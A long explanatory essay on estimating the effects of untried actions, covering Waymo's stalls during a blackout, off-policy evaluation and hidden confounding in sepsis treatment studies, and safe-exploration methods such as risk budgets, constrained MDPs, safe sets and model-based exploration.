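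Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests than usual, and some stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the figure overstates the effect of slow answers.

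The delays affected other people too. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported from a city hearing that at least three Waymo cars had got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and stopped cars obstructed fire crews who had been called to two separate fires. A car that stops to ask is abstaining while it waits, and this can cause harm in the same way as other abstention, even though stopping seemed the cautious choice for each car.

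Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The theory covers the total number of questions but not when they arrive, so it explains little about that kind of failure. If 800 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about seven people can keep up on average. If a blackout makes every car ask once every three minutes, the company needs more than 130. A low average rate of asking doesn't prevent such a surge, because an event like a blackout makes the road unfamiliar to all the cars at the same time.

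Waymo has since added alerts for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Many of the cars had been sending nearly the same request, and a person can now answer part of it once for the whole fleet. Reusing an answer this way is sensible if the junctions really are similar. However, a car that sends fewer requests because its area is marked as blacked out is also less likely to get help at a dark junction where something else is wrong.

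## The case for learning from records and simulators

Even if no supervisor knows what an action does, someone may already have tried it. Doctors disagree, hospitals follow different protocols and protocols change, so the records of a large health system include many treatments that a given doctor would avoid. A system could learn an action's effect from these past choices, or from a model of the patient or machine, without exposing anyone to new harm.

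Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by one policy to estimate how well another would do. Offline reinforcement learning learns a new policy from fixed records. Most medical research on learning systems uses only these two methods. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of reinforcement learning in healthcare. Three had tested their policy in a prospective trial on people, two had used a simulator, and 45 relied entirely on historical data.

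### Weighting the records of one decision

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records of patients with some condition, and its doctors gave a drug early in 2% of cases. The hospital wants to know how many patients would survive if everyone got the drug early. Let Aᵢ be 1 if patient i got it early, let Yᵢ be 1 if the patient survived, and let b(xᵢ) be the probability that doctors gave it early to a patient with recorded features xᵢ. The importance-weighted estimate is

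V = (1/n) Σ 1{Aᵢ = 1} Yᵢ / b(xᵢ).

Only a share b(x) of the patients with features x got the drug early, so weighting each of their records by 1/b(x) makes them represent the whole group. With b = 0.02, each early record has a weight of 50. The estimate then depends on only about 200 records, because the other 9,800 have a weight of zero. If doctors never gave the drug early, then b = 0, positivity fails, and there are no early records to weight.

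If 70% of the 200 patients survived, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for 10,000 treated patients. The estimate also depends on how many patients happened to get the drug. If 220 got it early instead of 200, and 70% survived, V is 77%. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which gives 70% again but adds a small bias.

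Records support modest changes better than drastic ones. For a policy that gives the drug early to 10% of patients, each record's weight is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the doctors' probability. That is 0.10/0.02 = 5 for early records and 0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.92 for the rest. The usual measure of how much data remains is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is about 7,500 for this policy and 200 for giving everyone the drug early. But the estimate is steadier mainly because most patients would be treated as before. Everything it implies about the early drug still comes from the same 200 people.

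### Ten decisions in a row

For a series of decisions, a record's weight is the product of the ratios for each step. Suppose a policy makes one yes-or-no choice a day for ten days, and each day there is a 0.5 chance that the doctor made the same choice. The chance that a record matches the policy on all ten days is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. About 10 of the 10,000 records would match, each with a weight of 1,024. If seven of those ten patients survived, the 95% interval for the survival rate is about 35% to 93%.

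If doctors agreed with the policy 90% of the time, about 3,500 records would match it at every step. Long sequences are therefore manageable only for policies close to existing practice, which leave less room for improvement over that practice.

Another method combines parts of different patients' records. Fitted Q-evaluation trains a model to predict the total reward from each state and action onwards, so it needs records of each step but not a single patient's record of the whole sequence. This greatly reduces the data needed, but it relies on the Markov assumption, so it ignores how a patient reached the recorded state. The model treats a patient whose blood pressure is normal and rising the same as one whose pressure is normal and falling, unless the designer includes the trend in the state.

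### Reasons that never reach the chart

Importance weights correct for differences between patients only if the records contain those differences. Suppose the drug has no effect. Half the patients have mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation, and 50% of them survive, compared with 80% of the others. Doctors notice the mottling but don't record it, and they give the drug early to 3% of the mottled patients and 1% of the others.

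Of the 200 patients who got the drug early, 150 had mottled skin. Of those 150, 75 survived, as did 40 of the other 50, for a combined survival rate of 57.5%. About 65% of the untreated patients survived. The drug has no effect, but it appears to kill more than seven of every hundred patients who get it. Statisticians call this hidden confounding. Ten million records would make the margin of error tiny but leave the estimate just as wrong.

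If the chart recorded whether each patient's skin was mottled, the weights would be 33.3 for mottled patients and 100 for the others, and the estimate would be the correct 65%. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how complete the notes are, and no test on the records alone can show that they are complete.

### Doubly robust estimates

Analysts can also predict outcomes directly. They fit a model m(x) of survival on the early drug and average its predictions over all patients. This gives steadier results than weighting but can be badly wrong if the model is. A doubly robust estimator starts from the prediction and uses the weights to correct it:

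V = (1/n) Σ [ m(xᵢ) + 1{Aᵢ = 1} (Yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) / b(xᵢ) ].

If the model predicts 60% survival for everyone and 65% of comparable treated patients survived, the second term adds the missing 5 points. If the model is right, its errors average out to zero, and mistakes in the weights don't bias the estimate. So the estimator needs only the model or the weights to be right. When both are slightly wrong, the bias is roughly the product of their errors, so weights off by 10% and predictions off by 5 points give a bias of about half a point.

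*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied such an estimator to a decision in intensive care. In septic shock, an infection makes blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors usually start with norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and may add a second drug such as vasopressin. In records from a Boston hospital, 53.8% of patients who had vasopressin added early died in hospital, compared with 38.1% of those on norepinephrine alone. The vasopressin patients were sicker from the start, with a median norepinephrine dose more than twice as high. After adjustment, the estimated difference in deaths within 14 days was 1.6 percentage points, with an interval from 7.8 points fewer to 5.5 points more.

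Adjustment removed most of an alarming and probably false association. But Zhang and colleagues had to drop 620 of 3,035 patients who were almost certain either to get or not to get one of the treatments being compared, so the result doesn't apply to them. For another drug, epinephrine, the estimate was 9.7 points fewer deaths in the Boston data and 0.7 points more in a second database, where the interval was more than 50 points wide.

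Hidden confounding can still bias a doubly robust estimator. If the chart omits mottled skin, the weights and the outcome model are wrong in the same way, and the estimator still gives 57.5%. Zhao (2026) similarly points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that agreement among several estimators is a useful check, but they may all depend on the same false assumption.

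### Conservative learning

Searching for the best policy makes errors worse. Suppose ten doses all give 70% survival, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points. The highest estimate will be about 78% on average. Estimates for rarely used doses have the largest errors, so an algorithm that picks the highest estimate tends to recommend the doses with the least evidence.

Conservative methods limit this. Batch-constrained Q-learning considers only actions that doctors took often enough in similar states:

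π(s) = the action a with the highest Q(s, a), among those with b(a | s) ≥ τ.

With τ set at 5%, the software would never recommend a drug that doctors gave early in 2% of cases. Conservative Q-learning instead lowers the estimated value of actions that the data do not support. Both methods abstain from untried doses, so they learn nothing about them. Neither method protects against recommending a common treatment that looks good only because doctors gave it to healthier patients. Zhao concludes that these algorithms reduce extrapolation but cannot recover causal effects that the data don't identify.

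### A rule for starting vasopressin

Sepsis became the standard test for these methods because treatment involves many decisions and there are large databases of intensive-care records. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained the AI Clinician to choose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Deaths were least common among patients whose actual doses had been close to its recommendations. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) replied with guidelines for checking whether such records contain everything the doctors relied on, and how many patients really support the estimate after weighting.

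*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is a more careful attempt at a narrower question. It used records of 14,453 patients from 232 US hospitals. From 3,608 of these patients, all in California, the algorithm learned a rule for whether to start vasopressin or wait, applied every hour. The main tests used 10,217 patients from other hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started the drug when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37.

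Care that matched the rule was associated with lower odds of death than care that didn't (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the test patients died. If the association were entirely causal, switching to care that matched the rule would lower a 41% risk of death to about 36%. CHEST Physician's *study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* quoted a clinician who took the study to show that "outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier".

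The rule would have started vasopressin in 8,884 test patients. Doctors gave the drug to 2,362 of them, but only 338, under 4% of the 8,884, got it in the hour the rule recommended. Because so few patients were treated exactly as the rule advised, the odds ratio relies on comparing individual hours of care, with a statistical model to connect them.

Kalimouttou and colleagues measured sensitivity to hidden confounding with an E-value, which is the smallest association a hidden factor would need, both with following the rule and with survival, to explain the whole result. The usual formula is

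E = R + √(R(R − 1)),

where R is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. Since death was common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. R is then 1/√0.81, or about 1.11, and E is 1.46. For the end of the interval nearest to no effect, 0.91, the same formula gives only about 1.27.

A hidden factor of that size is plausible. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that the data did not include antibiotic treatment or whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection, for example by draining an abscess. A team that treats the infection promptly may also start vasopressin promptly. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that early vasopressin may reflect closer monitoring.

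Their other checks also leave room for doubt:

- When they added features of the hospital and intensive-care unit for the largest test group, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01.
- The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps, or when they gave every part of the reward equal weight.
- They tested whether following the rule was linked to dying in an odd-numbered hour instead of an even one, which it could not plausibly affect. They found no significant link, but the interval ran from 0.94 to 1.44, so the test could have missed a distortion as large as the main result.

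The reward may also have favoured the drug. Murray and colleagues report that the algorithm lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for each reduction in norepinephrine, so many small gains could outweigh a death. Trials have shown that vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine. This reward could therefore lead an algorithm to start vasopressin early even if doing so saved no lives.

### What happened when hospitals tried it

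While these researchers were analysing records, a trial called VASSPR was directly testing when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho recommended starting vasopressin when the dose of other such drugs reached either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Each hospital began with a randomly chosen threshold and switched to the other every month. Doctors could override the recommendation for any patient.

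The results came out in October 2026. According to HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026), among 3,959 patients, 31.8% died within 28 days under the lower threshold and 33.0% under the higher one. Assuming the two groups were about equal in size and ignoring differences between hospitals, the 95% interval for the reduction in mortality is about −1.7 to 4.1 percentage points. A large benefit from the lower threshold is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

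An odds ratio of 0.81 would lower a 33% death rate to 28.5%. But this is not a fair prediction for VASSPR, because changing the threshold altered treatment for only some patients. Among those whose care was most likely to differ, 68.0% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 42.7% under the higher one. VASSPR could have missed a real but modest effect. It also didn't test the OVISS rule, which bases each patient's treatment on more than the norepinephrine dose.

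Still, the trial tested the rule's most prominent advice, to start at a lower dose. The median dose before vasopressin was 0.14 in one group and 0.34 in the other, a difference at least as large as the one between the rule and the doctors in OVISS. OVISS also linked following the rule to less than half the odds of needing a machine to do the kidneys' work. In VASSPR, the median number of days without such treatment was the same in both groups, though a median can miss differences when most patients never need the treatment. Europa Press' *Sepsis* reported slightly more cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, among patients treated early. The OVISS reward didn't include that harm, so the algorithm wasn't directly trained to avoid it.

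### How often records and trials agree

The RCT-DUPLICATE project is a broader test of how reliable records are than a disagreement about one drug. Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) used insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised drug trials, copying each trial's entry criteria, treatments and outcomes as closely as they could. The database and trial results had a correlation of 0.82, and in about two-thirds of the comparisons the database estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval.

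The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate closely using the claims, and 0.53 for the other 16. They divided the trials this way after seeing the results, so the difference is weaker evidence than a planned comparison would be. Still, it suggests that many apparent failures of database studies arise because the study and the trial were designed to answer slightly different questions.

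RCT-DUPLICATE is the best evidence that records can replace some trials. But the project chose drugs that many doctors already prescribed, and mostly compared one with another. A doctor's choice between two common tablets may depend on habit or price, whereas the decision to add vasopressin in the fourth hour of septic shock depends heavily on how the patient looks at the time. The project also could not evaluate doses that no doctor prescribed, because there would have been no insurance claims to analyse.

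### How time steps can mislead

Records can also mislead because of how researchers prepare them. Doctors act at irregular times, but most algorithms are designed for regular steps, so 43 of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had sorted the data into fixed intervals. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at 9:10 and raises the insulin at 9:20. With hourly intervals, a common method treats the increase as a response to the readings between 8:00 and 9:00, so the high reading at 9:10 appears to result from the insulin. In real intensive-care records, this method reversed the order of more than 70% of the measurements and insulin changes that fell in the same interval.

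Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. A trained program acted as a competent clinician and produced records with irregular gaps between decisions. Three algorithms learned from the original records and from versions resampled at intervals of 10 minutes, two hours and four hours. The researchers used each resulting policy to treat the virtual patients.

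All the policies trained on four-hour data did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original data. Evaluation on the resampled records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved, while evaluation on the original records was fairly accurate. The simulation may exaggerate the problem, because its gaps were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. But the policy and its evaluation used the same distorted data, so only running the policy exposed the fault.

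### What a simulator assumes about untried doses

Frost and colleagues could run their policies safely because they used the UVA/Padova simulator, which models how blood sugar responds to food and insulin. The FDA accepts the simulator as a substitute for preclinical animal studies, including for "artificial pancreas" software, but not for human trials.

A simulator can produce a result for any dose, including one that nobody has taken. That result comes from the equations, which researchers have fitted to doses that people did take. Suppose the risk of a serious bleed is 1% at one unit of a drug and 2% at two. In one model, the risk rises by a percentage point per unit, and in another it doubles with each unit. Both fit the data perfectly, but at four units the first predicts 4% and the second 8%. Running either model a million times would not show which is right. Knowledge of how the drug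 works might, and a simulator built on well-tested physiology is more trustworthy for that reason. (Driving simulators face the same question about how other drivers would react to an unfamiliar manoeuvre.)

A digital twin is a model of a particular patient or machine that its operators keep updating with new measurements. Some twins learn their equations from records. In *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025), five neural networks predict how a patient will change after each treatment. Every vital sign has a scale from 0 to 1, and the update is

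next state = present state + 0.05 × tanh(network output),

limited to the same scale. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no vital sign can move by more than 5% of its range in one step. This keeps the predictions stable, but it also means that no drug can make the virtual patient's blood pressure collapse within a single step. A policy that looks safe in such a model has not faced the sudden harm that makes an untried dose frightening.

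The system uses multiple networks to estimate the value of each treatment and queries an expert when their estimates differ too much. A large difference is a useful warning, but networks trained on the same records can produce similar estimates that are all wrong. Qin and colleagues trained and tested the system on artificial patients, so the results show that the software runs as intended but don't show that the twin predicts how real people respond.

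### When records can replace a trial

Records are most useful when many people have taken the action in similar cases, for reasons that are in the data or have nothing to do with the outcome. The best cases come close to an experiment, as when a drug shortage forces some hospitals to switch treatments, so that their patients get a different treatment for a reason other than how ill they looked. VASSPR took most of its data from routine medical records, but unlike in OVISS, the month determined the recommended threshold, so the sickest patients were no more likely than the rest to come under the lower one.

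Records can also reveal rare harms better than most trials. To show with 95% confidence that a drug causes a fatal reaction in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, researchers need about 3,000 treated patients with no such reaction. VASSPR, a large trial by the standards of intensive care, had roughly 2,000 patients in each group. A national database with 150,000 suitable records could supply 3,000 cases even of a treatment that doctors use only 2% of the time. Hidden confounding matters less when the reaction is distinctive and almost never happens without the drug.

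Good records may justify a change in policy for a short decision between familiar treatments, especially if the hospital monitors the results and can reverse the change. The evidence from OVISS justified a trial of earlier vasopressin, but not giving the drug to 87% of patients.

Records and simulators can help researchers decide whether an untried dose is worth testing and where to start, even though the records cover only other doses and a simulator can only extend what researchers learned from those. If a well-tested model predicts harm at four units and none at two, for example, a cautious first trial might use two and a quarter.

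## The case for trying within calculated limits

If the hospital goes ahead with that cautious first trial at two and a quarter units, somebody still has to work out how much risk the trial carries, how many such trials the hospital can accept, and what results would justify going on to two and a half.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) asked how a learning system could explore without taking actions that have very bad consequences. Their example was a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. One remedy they suggested was bounded exploration, which lets a system experiment freely where even the worst action does limited or recoverable harm. A drone can experiment well above the ground, for instance, because there is time to rescue it if something goes wrong.

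Researchers have since developed several ways of calculating such bounds. Some cap the total harm that exploration may cause and let the system take actions it classifies as risky as long as it stays under the cap. Others allow a new action only once evidence from similar actions shows that it is safe. Such a system never takes an action it currently classifies as risky, but it reclassifies actions as it learns.

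### A budget of probability

The simplest risk budget fixes the probability of at least one catastrophe during the whole period of exploration and divides it among the trials. If trial i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe, then over N trials

P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N.

This holds whether or not the trials are independent. To keep the total risk near 1% over 1,000 trials, each trial may carry a risk of about 1 in 100,000. The risks don't have to be equal. The hospital could allocate half of the total risk to ten important trials, at 1 in 2,000 each, and leave the other 990 with about 1 in 200,000 each.

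The calculation doesn't determine whether a risk budget should apply to each hospital or to all of them together. If 100 hospitals each accept an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.

The risk of a trial is also hard to estimate. To show by experiment alone that a dose causes a catastrophe less than once in 100,000 uses, the hospital would need about 300,000 uses without one, 300 times as many trials as it planned. The estimate therefore has to come from a model or from assumptions about the effects of similar actions.

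### A limit on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second score, called cost, to the usual model of rewards and states. In a dosing system, the reward might be months without a clot and the cost might measure bleeding. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use the standard form, which chooses the policy that

maximises E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

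Here r is the reward, c is the cost, γ is the discount on later steps and d is the limit. The designer doesn't have to say how many clot-free months would make up for a bleed. Wendl and colleagues add that keeping reward and cost separate stops an agent from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour.

However, the limit applies to the average cost. If d is 1, a policy with a cost of 1 in every run meets the limit, and so does a policy with a cost of 0 in 999 runs and 1,000 in the last. If a cost of 1 is a bruise and a cost of 1,000 is a death, most people would not consider these policies equally safe. The average also covers all starting states. If one patient in ten has weak kidneys, a policy could meet the limit even when the average cost for those patients is ten times the limit, as long as it is zero for everyone else.

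Discounting can also hide a catastrophe. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 500 counts as 0.0066, so a policy that is certain to cause a catastrophe at that step, and no other harm, would satisfy a limit of 0.01. A designer can avoid these problems by giving every catastrophe a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, dropping the discount, and ending the run at the first catastrophe. The limit d is then the highest allowed probability of a catastrophe, though very small probabilities are still hard to estimate.

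Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, require the system to stay within its limits at every step. This is stricter than requiring it to stay within them on average, since a policy can meet an average limit and still exceed it at some steps. They also point out that many methods for constrained problems guarantee safety only for the final policy, not for the policies the agent tries while learning.

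### A floor under the total reward

A conservative bandit limits exploration by comparing the system's results with those of the baseline policy. If the baseline earns μ₀ per round on average, the system must satisfy

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α) t μ₀

at every round t, where rᵢ is the expected reward of the action taken in round i and α is the share of the baseline's reward that the designer is willing to risk. With α = 0.05, the system must always stay above 95% of the baseline's total.

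Suppose 80 in 100 patients do well on the standard dose, and the software assumes an untried dose would help nobody. After giving 19 patients the standard dose, it can give the new dose to the twentieth, because even if that trial fails, the expected number of good outcomes is still 19/20 of what the standard dose would have produced for all 20. At one trial in every 20 patients, the hospital risks at most 40 of the 800 good outcomes expected among 1,000 patients.

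If a trial yields at worst a share w of the baseline's reward, the permitted share of trials is α/(1 − w). As results come in, the software can replace the assumed zero with a lower confidence bound on the new dose's success rate. If that bound reaches 60%, which is three-quarters of the baseline's rate, one patient in five can receive the new dose, and if it reaches 76%, every patient can.

This method needs only a well-measured baseline and a correct figure for the worst result, not a model of how the dose works. Its weak point is the figure for the worst result. If a fatal bleed is as bad as losing 100 times the reward of an ordinary patient, w is −100 and the rule permits only one trial in 2,020. A designer who scored the death as zero would run about 100 times too many trials.

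Unused allowance also builds up. After 19,000 patients on the standard dose, the rule would permit 1,000 worst-case trials in a row, because earlier patients' good results count towards the total. That may be acceptable when the worst trial wastes some electricity, but it is much harder to defend to the 1,000 patients in those trials.

### Growing a safe set

A safe set contains the states or actions shown, under stated assumptions, to respect a safety limit. The system starts with a few that people know to be safe and adds others as evidence comes in. Adding them relies on the same assumption as Liaw and Plaut's algorithm, that similar situations give similar results.

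Let g(s) measure how safe setting s is, and suppose it must never fall below a limit h. The smoothness constant L is again the most that g can change per unit of distance. If tests at s′ show that g(s′) is at least l, then g(s) is at least l − L|s − s′| at any other setting s. The system can therefore certify every setting within

(l − h)/L

of s′. With l = 1, L = 2 and h = 0, the radius is 0.5.

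Suppose s is a pump's speed setting and g(s) is how far the temperature stays below its limit. If the test was at setting 3, the system can certify every setting from 2.5 to 3.5 without trying the others. It can then run the pump at 3.5. If the lower bound on g there is 0.6, it can certify another 0.3, up to 3.8. The steps get shorter as the margin shrinks, so the system approaches the limit without crossing it. Early drug trials similarly raise the dose in small steps.

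The lower bound l has to allow for measurement error. Most methods calculate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses the tested points to predict a value, with a margin of error, for every untested point. The time needed to update the model grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about 1,000 times as long.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace it with an average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement changes only the averages close to it, so updates take the same time however much data there is. In the version they tested, the margin of error after n measurements within a distance λ is

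β = Lλ + (σ/n) √(2(1 + n) ln(2N√(1 + n)/δ)),

where σ is the size of the measurement noise, N is the number of states and δ is the permitted chance that any of the margins is wrong. The first term allows for real differences between a state and its neighbours, and the second allows for noise.

They used a grid of 400 cells with L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 5%. The margin is then about 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after 100. It never falls below 0.08, because the first term doesn't shrink with more data. The formula also divides the 5% probability budget equally among 800 unknown quantities, the reward and safety of each cell, so each gets 1 in 16,000.

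The algorithm explores until it is sure enough about the safety of every certified cell, then pursues reward inside the safe set. Murali and colleagues prove that it never enters an unsafe cell, except with probability δ, and that its final policy is close to the best one available in the safe set. The reward guarantee can be fairly loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and their discount factor of 0.99, the maximum total is 100, and if the algorithm stopped exploring once the margin reached 0.10, its total would be guaranteed only to be within 20 of the best.

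In tests on random grids, the new method and an older one based on Gaussian processes earned similar rewards, and neither entered an unsafe cell. A second test simulated a rover on a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain, where a slope above 29 degrees counted as unsafe. The new method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time and never exceeded the limit, while the older method took 10.73 seconds and exceeded it once.

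They also report that the new method certified 1,979 states as safe and the older one 674. But the grid has only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 can't be a count of distinct safe cells. The claim that the new method found nearly three times as much safe ground depends on that figure, though the speed comparison doesn't.

The method of Murali and colleagues saves computation, but they say it expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more steps to do so. That tradeoff may suit a small computer on a rover, but for many real systems, reducing the number of steps matters more than reducing computation. A hospital, for example, would usually rather compute for another ten seconds than run another trial on a patient.

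### Keeping a way back

A state can be safe in itself but have no safe exit. For example, a rover that drives down a gentle slope into a crater may be unable to leave because every way out is too steep. Murali and colleagues therefore add a state to the safe set only if the rover can reach it from the previous safe set and can return to that set through certified states.

Their rover always moves exactly as commanded. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, consider robots whose movements are partly random, such as a rover that skids on sand. In their version for a finite set of states, a state has to pass three tests:

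- The state itself is within the safety limit.
- The robot has a guaranteed way back to its starting safe set that never leaves the safe states.
- The robot can get there from the current safe set without passing through a state that fails either of the other tests.

The guarantee in the second test matters because small chances of skidding add up. If the rover has a 1% chance of going over an edge at each step of a 50-step return, it fails to get home about 40% of the time.

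*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) requires only that the system always have another safe action available, not that it be able to return to its starting point. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs with this property. A car that can always brake before the next obstacle is in such a zone, even if it can't reverse to where it began.

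Either rule makes an error recoverable only if the action can be reversed as expected. Stopping a drug is a poor way to reverse its effects if the drug stays in the body for weeks. Strictly requiring reversibility also excludes irreversible actions that do good, such as removing an inflamed appendix, which is often the right decision.

### Hopeful about reward, cautious about safety

Model-based methods learn how the system moves from state to state and use that model to decide what is safe to try. Instead of a single best guess, they keep a set of plausible models, each consistent with the data so far:

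F = {f : |f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ b σ(s, a) for every s and a}.

Here μ(s, a) is the predicted next state, σ(s, a) is the uncertainty of the prediction, and b is the level of caution the designer chooses. A plan counts as safe only if it is safe under every model in the set, and as worth trying if it would bring high reward or useful information under at least one of them.

Suppose a car's software knows only that the road's grip is between 0.6 and 1.0. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 34 metres to stop if the grip is 0.6 and about 20 metres if it is 1.0. The software keeps 34 metres clear but heads for the stretch of road where good grip would save the most time. If gentle braking on the way shows that the grip is at least 0.8, it can reduce the gap to about 25 metres.

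*ActSafe* (2024) is the starting point for much of the recent work. It keeps a set of policies that are safe under every plausible model and runs the ones whose results are hardest to predict. By the accompanying theorem, the agent is safe in every episode and, after the learning phase, comes within a chosen tolerance of the best policy in the largest safe set it can reach from its start. Wendl and colleagues point out that the agent ignores reward while it is learning and may perform very badly during that time. It also needs a reset after every episode.

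*Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) removed the need for resets, so the agent learns from a single continuous run. The longer paper on near-optimal control cited earlier develops the same work.

The agent looks for a plan that stays safe and ends in a known safe set under every plausible model, and that passes through a poorly understood state under at least one. The agent may not reach that state, because it doesn't fully know how it moves, but Prajapat and colleagues show that it learns something either way. If it reaches the state, it takes a measurement there. If it ends up far from where the model predicted, the prediction must have been poor somewhere along the path, where the agent has just collected data. Because the agent can replan after each useful measurement, it rarely has to return to the safe set,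 though it always has a safe way to do so.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stays within its limits at every step and stops exploring after a finite time. With a further assumption that it already knows the safe set's dynamics fairly well, it ends with a policy close to the best it could have found. These results depend on several other assumptions:

- The agent starts in a safe set, where a known policy can keep it indefinitely.
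- The noise never exceeds a known limit.
- The true dynamics are smooth, and the designer knows a bound on how complicated they are.

A finite learning time may still be very long. If each prediction can be off by 0.01 and the dynamics can multiply earlier errors by up to 1.5 at each step, the error after ten steps can reach 1.13, more than 100 times as large. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their bound grows exponentially with the planning horizon when errors grow this way. For one common type of model, they say their learning time matches the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors. With a four-number state and a tolerance of 0.01, those factors amount to a nearly 10,000-fold difference, ignoring constants.

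Their simulations were more encouraging. In one, a drone had to follow a heart-shaped path despite unknown aerodynamic effects, and in the other, a car had to follow a race track. The researchers compared their algorithm with one that never learned and one that explored before starting the task. Over ten runs of each task, their algorithm's total regret was about a tenth of that of either alternative. Calculating each set of commands for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time control.

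The simulated drone had to learn exactly how it would move around obstacles whose locations were known, while the Martian rover had to learn which cells were safe, with its motion already known exactly. A dosing system may have to learn both how a patient's blood will respond and exactly where the dangerous range begins, so it would need both kinds of method at once.

Wendl and colleagues, writing in January 2026, start from a policy that is safe but not very good. A developer can train this fallback policy on old records or in a simulator, and the agent switches to it when the risk gets too high. Before each action a in state s, the agent checks whether

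cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d,

where Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback policy for the rest of the run. Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already used 4. Ignoring the discount, an action with an estimate of 5 is allowed, because the total would be 9. An action with an estimate of 7 would bring the total to 11, so the agent uses the fallback policy instead.

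The agent practises new behaviour in its learned model, where a run ends whenever the check would fail. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback policy would have collected from that point, so it learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that the average cost stays within the limit in every episode, with high probability, and that average regret per episode approaches zero. ActSafe's guarantee covers only the performance of the final policy.

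The method was tested on several simulated tasks and on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car started with a fallback policy from a simulator and learned on the track. In the simulated tasks where the dynamics changed between training and use, only this method stayed within the cost limit every time. The real car also stayed within it throughout five training runs, and by the end it earned about twice the reward of the policy it started with.

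This is some of the best evidence that a machine can learn safely outside a simulator. But five successful runs rule out, at 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 45% per run. In addition, the limit was on average cost, and a remote-controlled car that hits a tyre does little damage. Wendl and colleagues list limits on particular states and learning without resets as open problems.

The software also differs from the theory. The proof requires a model whose uncertainty range always contains the true value, while the software estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks. Wendl and colleagues found this estimate reliable in practice, but as with the digital twins described earlier, networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong.

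### What a wrong constant does

The pump example assumed L = 2. Suppose the true value is 4. The system still certifies every setting within 0.5 of the tested one, but the temperature margin might fall to zero only 0.25 away. At the edge of the certified range, g could be as low as

1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1,

well past the limit of 0. Up to half of what the system calls safe may be unsafe, and more precise measurements at setting 3 would not reveal it.

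A constant that is too large is safer but can stop exploration. With L = 8, the radius shrinks to 0.125. If the pump's settings are 0.25 apart, the system can't certify even the next setting, so it stays at setting 3 permanently.

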